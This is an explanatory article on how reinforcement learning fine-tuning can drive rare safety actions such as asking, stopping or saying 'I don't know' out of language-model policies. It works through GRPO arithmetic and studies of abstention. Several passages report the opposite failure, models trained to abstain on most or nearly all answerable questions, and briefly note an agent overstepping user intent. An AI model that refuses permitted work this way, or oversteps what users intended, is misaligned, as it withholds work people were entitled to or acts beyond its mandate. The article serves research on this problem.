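# How reinforcement learning removes rare safety-critical actions from a policy

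## What it means for a safe action to disappear from a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions. A scoring rule gives each action a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. AI developers apply it to large language models, usually late in training, to make them better at mathematics, programming and long tasks on a computer. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, making one action more likely makes others less likely. Sometimes these include safe options, which are actions that are right in only a minority of situations but can prevent harm in them. Examples are stopping, refusing, asking for confirmation, and answering "I don't know", which researchers call abstention.

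Developers deliberately train models to take such actions. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, to ask before it completes a purchase, sends an email or otherwise changes something in the outside world. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of relevant cases (OpenAI thinks the true figure is higher) and in 100.0% of financial transactions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Rates like these can change from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 oversteps the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still seldom. Comparing two releases is not enough to tell whether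 reinforcement learning caused the change, since much else may differ between them.

### An agent that may proceed or stop

In a hypothetical example, an agent tidies up files on people's computers, and in each task it can either proceed or stop and ask. In 99 of 100 tasks, the files are junk and asking only wastes the user's time. In the other one, the folder holds the only copy of the user's photographs.

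| | Ordinary tasks | Hazardous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks | 99 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Reward for proceeding | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for stopping and asking | 0 | 1 |
| How often the agent stops before reinforcement learning | 5% | 30% |

The last row describes the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses among its possible actions in a given situation, or state. For a language model the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues set out in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). The network does not output probabilities directly. It outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

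$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

With two actions only the gap between the logits matters. A gap of 2.94 in favour of proceeding leaves stopping with 5%, and a gap of 0.85 leaves it with 30%. Every further 2.3 divides the odds of stopping by ten. (A real model applies the softmax once per token, or word fragment, and the probability of a response is the product of all those steps. "Stopping" then covers every response that amounts to asking.)

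The 5% and 30% come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Here the examples might be transcripts of an assistant asking before it deletes a folder. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each example. This loss is 3.0 for a response at 5% and 0.1 for one at 90%, so training strongly raises the probability of examples the model would hardly ever produce by itself.

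RL fine-tuning trains a model on its own responses, called rollouts, to increase its expected reward. Only responses that the model produces receive a score. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The update depends on the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than the average it is compared with. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the family of algorithms to one product, the advantage times the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one less likely.

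*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way of getting the average, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times (64 times in that work), and each rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Take eight rollouts of an ordinary task, of which seven proceed and one stops. The mean is 0.875, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38, and the one that stopped gets −2.65. Now take eight rollouts of a hazardous task that all proceed. All eight are wrong and all eight score 0, so nobody deviates from the average and the group teaches nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the point in general form: equal scores within a group push its contribution to the gradient toward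 zero, however many of the rollouts were wrong.

The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, works against the loss of safe actions. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. But the penalty can be small. If the agent never stopped in hazardous tasks, and the reference model stops in 30% of them, the divergence there would be ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. With *DeepSeekMath*'s weight of 0.04, the penalty would be about 0.014. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty.

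### Extinction, and what resembles it

An action goes extinct when its probability falls so low that the model practically never samples it, so training no longer receives reward for it. The probability stays above zero, because a softmax with finite logits cannot output zero, but it is too small relative to the number of samples. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formula, in which an outcome with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ independent samples with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Outcomes with probability far below $1/n$ therefore rarely appear. With 64 rollouts per group, an action at 30% is practically certain to appear. An action at one in a thousand appears in about 6% of groups, and an action at one in a hundred thousand appears in fewer than one group in a thousand. The paper applies the formula to correct solutions to reasoning problems,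 not safe actions, but the arithmetic is the same. Once stopping is this rare, the agent practically never receives the reward for it, even though the rules may still give it a full point.

A falling rate of stopping doesn't prove extinction, because many stops are unnecessary. The example agent stops in 5.25% of all tasks, and 4.95 of those percentage points come from ordinary tasks, where asking is a nuisance. Training should remove those stops. Real systems also stop needlessly. When ChatGPT agent was tested for social bias, OpenAI attributed its wrong answers on questions that gave enough information largely to mistaken refusals, which it graded as errors. If the example agent's overall rate fell to 0.3%, it might have lost all its needless stops and kept every useful one, whereas at zero it would have lost the useful ones too. These two declines would look almost the same on a chart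 of the overall rate, so extinction refers only to the probability of stopping in hazardous states.

A model can also seem to have lost a safe action when it still has the ability but doesn't use it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models math problems that lacked necessary information or were otherwise unsolvable, with an explicit instruction to reply "I don't know" in such cases. The models did so only 17% to 54% of the time. When the researchers interrupted failed attempts partway through the reasoning and asked why the question had no answer, the models often explained it correctly. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations could also distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, mostly with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. Without retraining, an intervention during the reasoning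 raised abstention from 17% to 61% in the model that had abstained least, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 62% to 61%.

The experiment did not compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, so it does not show how the gap arose. It does show that a model can recognize a hazard without acting on it. A model may recognize that a folder is irreplaceable and still stop only once in a hundred thousand tries, in which case the action is extinct even though the model still has the knowledge behind it. An underused action is not necessarily extinct. An action taken 17% of the time would appear about eleven times in 64 rollouts if that rate were the same for every question, which is often enough for a reward to reinforce it.

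### Four situations in which a safe option loses out

Training may never reward the safe option. This is normal in mathematical training, where every question has an answer and "I don't know" gets no reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that refusals of unanswerable questions can fall by more than 80% under such training. The example agent would be in the same position if its training contained no hazardous tasks, or if the reward for stopping were 0 in those too. More sampling would not help, because no sample would be rewarded for stopping.

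A safe action can also disappear when it earns exactly the same reward as a more common action. Suppose the grader only checks that the junk is gone at the end. An agent that asks, waits for a yes and then deletes gets the same reward as one that deletes straight away. The research group Geodesic uses a toy model to show how training can still make asking rarer. Under a softmax policy, each action's logit moves in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. The two actions have equal advantages, so the more likely one gets the larger push, and at 95% against 5% the push is nineteen times as large. The ratio between their probabilities keeps growing as long as a third, worse action keeps the average reward below theirs. Without one, both advantages are zero and so is the expected update. With few rollouts, luck in the first few steps can decide which action comes to dominate,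 even if both start equally likely. Geodesic does not claim that the toy model proves anything about language models.

A reward that favours stopping may have little effect if the policy rarely stops. If the agent stops in one of a thousand attempts at a hazardous task, 99% of groups of eight rollouts contain no stop. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt shrinks toward zero as the standard deviation of its reward shrinks, even when the average reward is far below the maximum. For the hazardous task, the standard deviation is 0.46 when the agent stops in 30% of attempts and 0.03 when it stops in 0.1%, so an agent that almost never stops learns almost nothing from the task.

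Finally, the hazardous state itself may be rare, whatever the agent does in it. A random batch of 16 tasks contains no hazardous one about 85% of the time, so most updates do nothing to reinforce stopping, while the ordinary tasks keep discouraging it. The example agent starts in this situation, with a 30% chance of stopping in the hazardous state. If training on ordinary tasks also lowers that chance, the agent will sample too few stops even when a hazardous task appears. A useful stop then requires both a rare task and a rare choice, so its probability is the product of two small probabilities.

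### Why the average reward hides the loss

Developers watch the average reward during training. Before reinforcement learning, the example agent averages 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.9435. An agent that always proceeds averages 0.99, because it earns one point in 99 of 100 tasks and nothing in the other.

| Policy | Stops in ordinary tasks | Stops in hazardous tasks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
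| After SFT | 5% | 30% | 0.9435 |
| Always proceeds | 0% | 0% | 0.990 |
| Needless stops gone, useful ones kept | 0% | 30% | 0.993 |
| Ideal | 0% | 100% | 1.000 |

Training that removes the safe option thus raises the score from 0.9435 to 0.99, so the curve looks like success. The scores of an agent that has lost its caution and one that has kept it differ by only 0.003. This is about the standard error of the average on a test of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, so the test could not reliably detect the difference. Under this reward, an agent also misses just one point for deleting a photo collection, the same as for asking an unnecessary question.

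Shi and colleagues found something close to this. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, once on ordinary mathematics questions and once with a tenth of those questions replaced by unanswerable variants. The first version refused 1% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems, and the second refused 81%. Both scored 70% on MATH-500, a standard test of answerable questions, and they scored 90% and 88% on the easier GSM8K. The largest gap among the five answerable tests was 55% against 47%, on a set of only 40 problems. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy alone would pick the first model, which almost never refuses unanswerable questions.

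A model's average score can stay the same while the tasks it solves change. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a model scored 24% on a language test both before and after RLVR, solving 12 questions each time. Only ten of those questions were the same, so it had lost two it previously solved and gained two others. Testing the example agent on hazardous tasks alone reveals this kind of loss. In 100 such tasks, the agent that kept its caution stops about 30 times, while the one that always proceeds never stops.

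## When the reward never pays for abstaining

The file-tidying agent could earn a full point for stopping when that was useful. But in reinforcement learning on mathematics or factual questions, a correct answer usually scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. This is the simplest way for a policy to lose a safe option, and the best measured, because abstentions are easy to count.

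### The confidence below which abstaining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns $r_c$, a wrong one $r_w$ and an abstention $r_a$, and suppose the model would be right with probability $p$ if it answered. Answering then earns $p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w$ on average, while abstaining earns $r_a$ for certain. Abstaining is the better choice when $r_a$ exceeds that average, which happens when

$$p < \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

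The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. It depends only on where $r_a$ lies between the other two rewards.

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Abstaining pays if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |

The first row is the usual binary reward. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average and an abstention earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The second row penalizes errors, but abstentions incur the same penalty, so guessing is still favored.

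When the model has no chance of answering a question correctly, a guess and an abstention both earn 0 under the binary reward, so the update from that question doesn't change the probability of abstaining. Abstention becomes less likely because of the questions the model can sometimes answer. In a group with three correct answers, four wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is 0.375, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.29, and the abstention gets −0.77, the same as each wrong answer. Because one network produces the responses to all questions, making "I don't know" less likely on questions the model can answer tends to make it less likely on questions it can't.

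### Unsolvable mathematics problems

To test this, Shi and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, make ordinary competition math problems unsolvable. It deleted a necessary condition, made one vague, introduced a contradiction, asked about an object not in the problem, or removed the question. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples by hand and judged 87% of the changes sound. Every prompt, answerable or not, ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

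They then trained four models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), once on answerable problems only and once with a tenth of the problems made unanswerable. PPO is an older algorithm similar to GRPO, but it takes its comparison value from a second trained network instead of a group of rollouts. On the unanswerable problems, a refusal earned a reward of 1 and any other response earned 0. The table gives the refusal rates of the trained models on three sets of unanswerable questions: UMWP (word problems labelled by people), SelfAware (factual questions such as where all the aliens live) and a held-out set of the competition problems made unanswerable.

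| Model | UMWP: ordinary / with a tenth unanswerable | SelfAware: same | Spoiled problems: same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 1% / 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 2% / 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 0% / 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 0% / 75% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP questions before training and 8% after ordinary training. The four models started with average refusal rates between roughly 0 and 20%, so the reported drop of more than 80% is relative to a low starting rate. A response counted as a refusal only if the answer box contained the exact words "I don't know", so a model that wrote "not enough information" there would have been scored as if it had guessed.

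In the SelfAware column, training on mathematics raised refusals of unanswerable factual questions to as much as 99%, which looks like the best result in the table. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the model had started refusing factual questions in general, because all five tests of answerable questions consist of mathematics and science problems.

The researchers also varied the share of training problems that were unanswerable. At 1%, the models refused about as rarely as at 0%. Qwen2.5-7B refused about 80% of unanswerable questions on average at a 10% share, and about 95% at 30% and 50%. The small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused only about 15% at a 10% share but about 90% at 30%, although both runs scored refusals the same way. The paper does not explain the jump. A possible reason is that this model hardly ever refused mathematics problems at the start, and a refusal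 that is never sampled cannot be rewarded.

Some of this came with lower accuracy on answerable problems. When a tenth of the problems were unanswerable, most of the changes were losses of up to 5 percentage points (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K), though losses reached 10 points on the test with only 40 problems. When half were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

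A small extension of the threshold shows why a half is a dangerous share. Let $q$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell. Refusing earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)\,p$, so refusing pays when

$$p < \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A model that could not tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would have to use the overall share of unanswerable problems as its $q$. At a 10% share, it should refuse only problems that it has less than an 11% chance of solving. At 30% the limit rises to 43%, and at 50% it reaches 100%, so the best policy is to refuse everything. The trained models did better than this, so they had learned to distinguish the problems to some degree, but when half the problems are unanswerable, any doubt favors refusal.

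### Factual questions, and a loss that a better reward did not undo

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same loss on general-knowledge questions. They trained two models with GRPO on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine. The prompt told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0.

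| Results on NaturalQuestions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| After binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| After SFT on the reference answers | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| After binary reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| After SFT on the reference answers | 30.1% | 0.0% | 69.9% |

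Abstention disappeared early in training, and accuracy then rose steadily. Llama also gave fewer wrong answers, so the change looks like an improvement at first. Qwen had abstained more often before training, and its 32.5 points of abstention were replaced, on net, by 14 points of correct answers and 18.5 points of wrong ones. Some of its abstentions were therefore needless, but training also removed those that had prevented wrong answers. The loss extended to questions unlike the training data, such as biomedical ones, where Qwen's abstention rate fell from 21.8% to 0.0%.

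In the rows for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), abstention also fell to 0.0%, even though the model only imitated reference answers, with no sampling and no reward. SFT even raises the probability of answers that the model had no way of knowing, while reinforcement learning strengthens only correct answers that the model itself produced. Under both methods, the training signal never treats abstaining as the right response. This part of the problem is therefore not specific to reinforcement learning, and using SFT on the same answers instead would not have preserved abstention.

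A measured abstention rate of 0.0% is weak evidence that the policy had lost the action, because the researchers tested with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest next token, so an abstention could have kept a few percent of the probability and still never appeared. Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence. They first trained Llama entirely on the binary reward, then switched to one that gave +1 for abstaining whenever none of the eight rollouts was correct. Abstention stayed at 0.0%. Based on their settings, the second stage produced about 77,000 responses, sampled at full randomness, and the researchers attribute the failure to the absence of abstentions among them. By then, the policy abstained too rarely for the corrected reward to reinforce it.

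In variants where only some of the first-stage questions used the binary reward, the final models still abstained. Even when three quarters of the first-stage questions used it, the final model abstained on 47.0% of questions.

### When abstaining takes over

Raising $r_a$ above $r_w$ is the obvious repair, and Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tried it in its plainest form: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions supplied with web pages that may or may not contain the answer, and let the model reason before answering. They also varied the reward for abstaining. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which before training answered 48.8% correctly and abstained on 7.7%, follow the threshold closely. (The paper reports accuracy minus errors for some of these runs; the shares of correct answers follow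 by arithmetic.)

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 should affect questions the model has a 50% to 75% chance of answering correctly. On these questions, the model should lose between one and three correct answers for each wrong answer it avoids. Correct answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6, a ratio of 1.7 to one. The policy seems to respond to the reward for abstaining roughly in line with the formula.

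Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best because it produces the highest truthfulness score. But that score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what the neutral reward trains the model to maximize. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward depends on how much harm an error does where the model will be used, which no benchmark can determine.

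The neutral reward helped most on a subset of questions that almost no method could answer. The model trained with it abstained on 84.5% of them, while the model trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly. Without the web pages, the neutral reward reduced correct answers more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its correct answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

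The three-valued reward can also make a model abstain far too often. When Gao and colleagues applied it to NaturalQuestions, without web pages or reasoning, Llama abstained on 53.6% of questions and Qwen on 83.0%. Both gave fewer correct answers than before training. In runs with a batch size of 64, Llama soon abstained on every question, so this time answering was the action that went extinct. All rollouts then received the same reward, so learning stopped.

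They trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, most groups that affect abstention are of this kind, because the model often fails all eight attempts at a question. Suppose seven rollouts are wrong and one abstains. The mean reward is −0.875, and the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 while each wrong answer gets −0.38. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.9 would make the abstention only slightly better than an error, but its advantage would still be +2.65, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion.

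Groups with some correct answers do not reliably discourage abstention. Wei and colleagues call them anti-abstention groups and found that abstention became rarer in them. But with the neutral reward, an abstention falls below the group's average only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and an abstention, the mean reward is −0.625 and the abstention still gets an advantage of +0.90. The correct answer gets +2.33, so the model also learns to answer. Many of these questions lie below the threshold of 0.5 when training starts, so the reward favours abstaining on them at that point. However, the model could have learned to answer some of them. Llama improved from 38.7% to 56.3% correct under the binary reward, and a policy that has already switched to abstaining no longer makes the attempts that lead to this improvement.

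Qwen's 83.0% abstention rate is less clearly a mistake. If a wrong answer really does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the trained model scores 6.8 points per hundred questions (11.9 correct minus 5.1 wrong), compared with −21.5 before training. Under that assumption, training improved the model, even though it now answers too few questions to be helpful.

Three-valued rewards do not always have this result. Wei and colleagues also tested on NaturalQuestions without web pages, using the same Llama model and rewards as Gao and colleagues, but their model abstained on about 25% of questions, less than half as often as Gao and colleagues' model. The two studies differed in their training questions and in the reasoning they allowed before the answer, and the experiments do not show which difference was responsible.

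The choice of grader also affects how often a model abstains. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple string-matching rule, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got none right. The rule may have pushed the share of accepted answers below the threshold at which abstaining earns more reward, because string matching rejects many correct answers for their wording. If it rejects half of them, a question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time is marked correct only 40% of the time.

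A model can learn to abstain too often without reinforcement learning, just as it can stop abstaining without it. R-Tuning is a supervised method that finds the questions a model cannot answer and then trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a Llama model trained this way on NaturalQuestions abstained on 87.8% of multiple-choice science questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from 81.7% to 10.3%.

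### Rewards that depend on the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same for hard and easy questions. Gao and colleagues made the reward depend on the group of eight rollouts for each question. If at least one rollout is correct, they treat the question as one the model can answer, and an abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, an abstention gets +1.

This changes the threshold below which abstaining beats answering. Suppose the other seven rollouts all attempt an answer and each is right with probability $p$. Abstaining then earns +1 if all seven fail and −1 otherwise, so it beats answering when $(1-p)^7 > p$, which happens when $p$ is below about 0.20. With groups of four the threshold would be 0.32, so smaller groups should produce more abstention. Llama did abstain more with groups of four (56.8% of questions) than with groups of eight (40.6%). With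 groups of sixteen the rate was 42.2%, although the calculation predicts a further fall. Abstaining also encourages more abstaining, because if half of the other rollouts abstain, fewer attempts remain that could succeed, and the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.31. When Gao and colleagues used this reward alone from the start, Llama got 36.0% right, slightly less than before training.

The paper's remedy has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the binary reward, so a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions scores 0 throughout and provides no learning signal. This removes much of the early push toward abstaining, while the other half of the questions keeps the policy from losing abstention altogether. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for all questions.

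| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Two stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The two-stage model gives more correct answers than the untrained one and far fewer wrong ones. Compared with the binary model, its rate of correct answers is 13.6 points lower and its error rate is 27 points lower. For Qwen, the two-stage model got 26.3% of questions right and 24.2% wrong. That makes it more useful than the model that abstained on 83.0% of questions, although it scores lower if a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains.

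Training a model to abstain this way works only if the training questions are hard enough. When the two-stage method used questions that the original model answered correctly about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and answered 51.0% incorrectly. Abstaining could earn a reward, but the model almost never received it because nearly every group contained a correct answer.

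*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining according to how often attempted answers are correct. It sets the ideal reward at $1 - 2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers among the rollouts that attempt one. This reward is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all do. Answering has an average reward of $2\hat p - 1$, so abstaining has the higher reward exactly when $\hat p$ is below 0.5. That is the same fixed threshold the paper presents its formula as correcting. The formula changes only how strongly the reward favours abstaining or answering.

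Using this value directly as the reward in GRPO weakens the reinforcement of rare correct answers to hard questions, because it raises the mean that all rollouts in a group share. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.12 if abstaining earns the fixed reward of 0. If abstaining earns $1 - 2\hat p$, which is 0.67 here, that advantage drops to +1.54. Pan and colleagues therefore compute the advantages with the fixed reward first and then add $1 - 2\hat p$ to those of the abstentions. The correct answer keeps its advantage of +2.12, and the advantage of each abstention rises from +0.71 to +1.37.

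This strengthens abstention most in groups without a correct answer, which are the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for runaway abstention and partly switch off. The results do not show which approach is sounder. Pan and colleagues ran each setting only once, for just 20 steps. Their method had a higher F1 score than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, when 15 or 16 would be expected by chance. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model abstains on with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. On accuracy, their method did better on 11 of 24. A weaker version of the adjustment did worse than both the full adjustment and no adjustment, which looks more like variation between runs than a property of the method.

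A third design also rewards the model for explaining why it can't answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on examples of abstaining so that it could already sample that action. "I don't know" then earned a reward of 0.3 on an unanswerable problem, plus 0.7 if the model also named what was missing and a second model confirmed it. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" earned −1, while a wrong answer earned 0.

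The penalty guards against over-abstention and sets a high threshold for abstaining. A model with a 70% chance of solving a problem, if a solution exists, should abstain only when it is at least 63% sure that none does. If it cannot say what is missing, it has to be 85% sure. Under the rule that Shi and colleagues used, 41% would have been enough. Liang and colleagues report that their model abstained much better than the one they started from and rivalled far larger systems on unanswerable questions. For an agent that asks before acting, this kind of reward is closer to what a user wants than a reward for a bare refusal, since a useful question also names what the agent needs to know.

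### Abstention in released models

The experiments so far used small open models and rewards that the researchers chose. Developers of commercial systems rarely publish their rewards, so outsiders can only observe how often the finished model abstains. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds, including questions with false premises, missing context or answers that nobody knows. They tested 20 models and used a language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It counted responses that pointed out the gap or asked for clarification as abstentions, as well as a literal "I don't know".

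Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often invented a condition missing from the question, or gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt while reasoning. A larger reasoning budget raised accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

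The 24% does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because both models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, learned to reason by imitating transcripts from another model. The result fits the SFT rows for NaturalQuestions better than it fits the binary reward, though the reward used to train the imitated model may have influenced the transcripts. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open family of models with a published checkpoint for each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that post-training as a whole improved abstention except where context was missing, but that the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, made abstention worse.

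These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Wei and colleagues tested two somewhat later OpenAI models on their four sets of factual questions. According to their figures, o3 abstained on at most 1% of questions in every set, although up to 49% of its answers were wrong. GPT-5, the newer of the two, abstained on between 3% and 11%, so abstention does not always decline from one generation of reasoning models to the next. The reason for the difference is not public.

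Pan and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on parts of AbstentionBench. On questions whose answers had changed since the benchmark's cut-off date, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained 73% of the time, GPT-5.2 36% and Gemini 3 20%. A model with newer training data can know the newer answer, so a low rate on these questions is not necessarily a failure. That explanation doesn't apply to mathematics problems with missing information. The three models abstained on 62%, 68% and 62% of these unanswerable problems, respectively, and never on an answerable one. The samples were small (Pan and colleagues' own model scored 57% on this part and 64% on the full set), but all three models still answered about a third of the unanswerable problems.

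## How the policy gradient shrinks an action and why it recovers slowly

A rare action would recover slowly even if training could try every action and measure its average reward exactly, because the gradient of the expected reward changes the probabilities of rare actions less than those of common ones. When a corrected reward failed to bring back abstention in Llama, Gao and colleagues instead blamed a lack of abstentions among its rollouts.

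### The two factors in the update

Take a single state, such as one hazardous task of the file-tidying agent. Action $a$ has logit $z_a$, probability $\pi(a)$ and reward $r(a)$, and the expected reward is

$$J = \sum_b \pi(b)\, r(b)$$

Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial z_a} = \pi(b)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a)\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. Inserting this into the sum leaves

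$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\,r(a) - \pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b) = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big)$$

The term in brackets is the advantage. The factor $\pi(a)$ appears because an action contributes to the expected reward in proportion to how often the policy takes it. In training with rollouts, this factor corresponds to how often the action appears in the sample.

Suppose stopping earns 1 and proceeding earns 0. If the agent stops 30% of the time, stopping has an advantage of 0.70 and its logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. If it stops 1% of the time, the advantage is 0.99, but the rate is only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Supervised fine-tuning on an example of stopping would instead raise the logit faster when stopping is rarer, because the rate is one minus the probability of stopping, which is 0.70 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

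### Decline and recovery with two actions

Now let stopping earn 0 and proceeding earn 1, and call the probability of stopping $p$. The average reward is $1-p$, so the logit of stopping falls at a rate of $p(1-p)$ and the logit of proceeding rises at the same rate. The gap between them changes by $2p(1-p)$ per unit of time, and a small change in the gap changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Together,

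$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2p^2(1-p)^2$$

One unit of time passes when the learning rates of successive steps add up to 1, for example after ten steps at 0.1. The $p$ is squared because rarity slows the change in two ways. The gradient is small, and the softmax is flatter at low probabilities, so the same change in the logits changes the probability less.

For small $p$ the solution is close to $1/(2t)$, so each further tenfold drop in $p$ takes about ten times as long as the one before. An agent that initially stops 30% of the time reaches 1% after 52 units of $t$, 0.1% after 505 and 0.01% after 5,007.

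If the developers then reverse the rewards, only the sign of the equation changes. Starting from $p_0$, stopping reaches one half after

$$T = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0}\right) + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

This time is about 54 units when the probability starts at 1% and about 5,009 when it starts at 0.01%. (If the rewards differ by $\Delta$ instead of 1, these times are divided by $\Delta$.) Starting from 0.01%, about half the time passes before the probability reaches 0.02%, so someone watching the rate of stopping would see almost no change and might conclude that the new reward doesn't work.

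Under the exact gradient, recovery is slow but takes no longer than the decline. The probability climbs back through the same values in the same time, and a corrected reward always restores the action if training lasts long enough. The loss becomes permanent only if something breaks this symmetry. Updates from other tasks can lower the probability of stopping in the hazardous state faster than that state's own gradient would. Real training also estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, and a rare action may be missing from all of them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with the second explanation. Its models learned to switch to a different action when the switch was common enough in their training corpus, but when it was rare, reinforcement learning only sharpened their existing preference.

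### Dividing by the standard deviation

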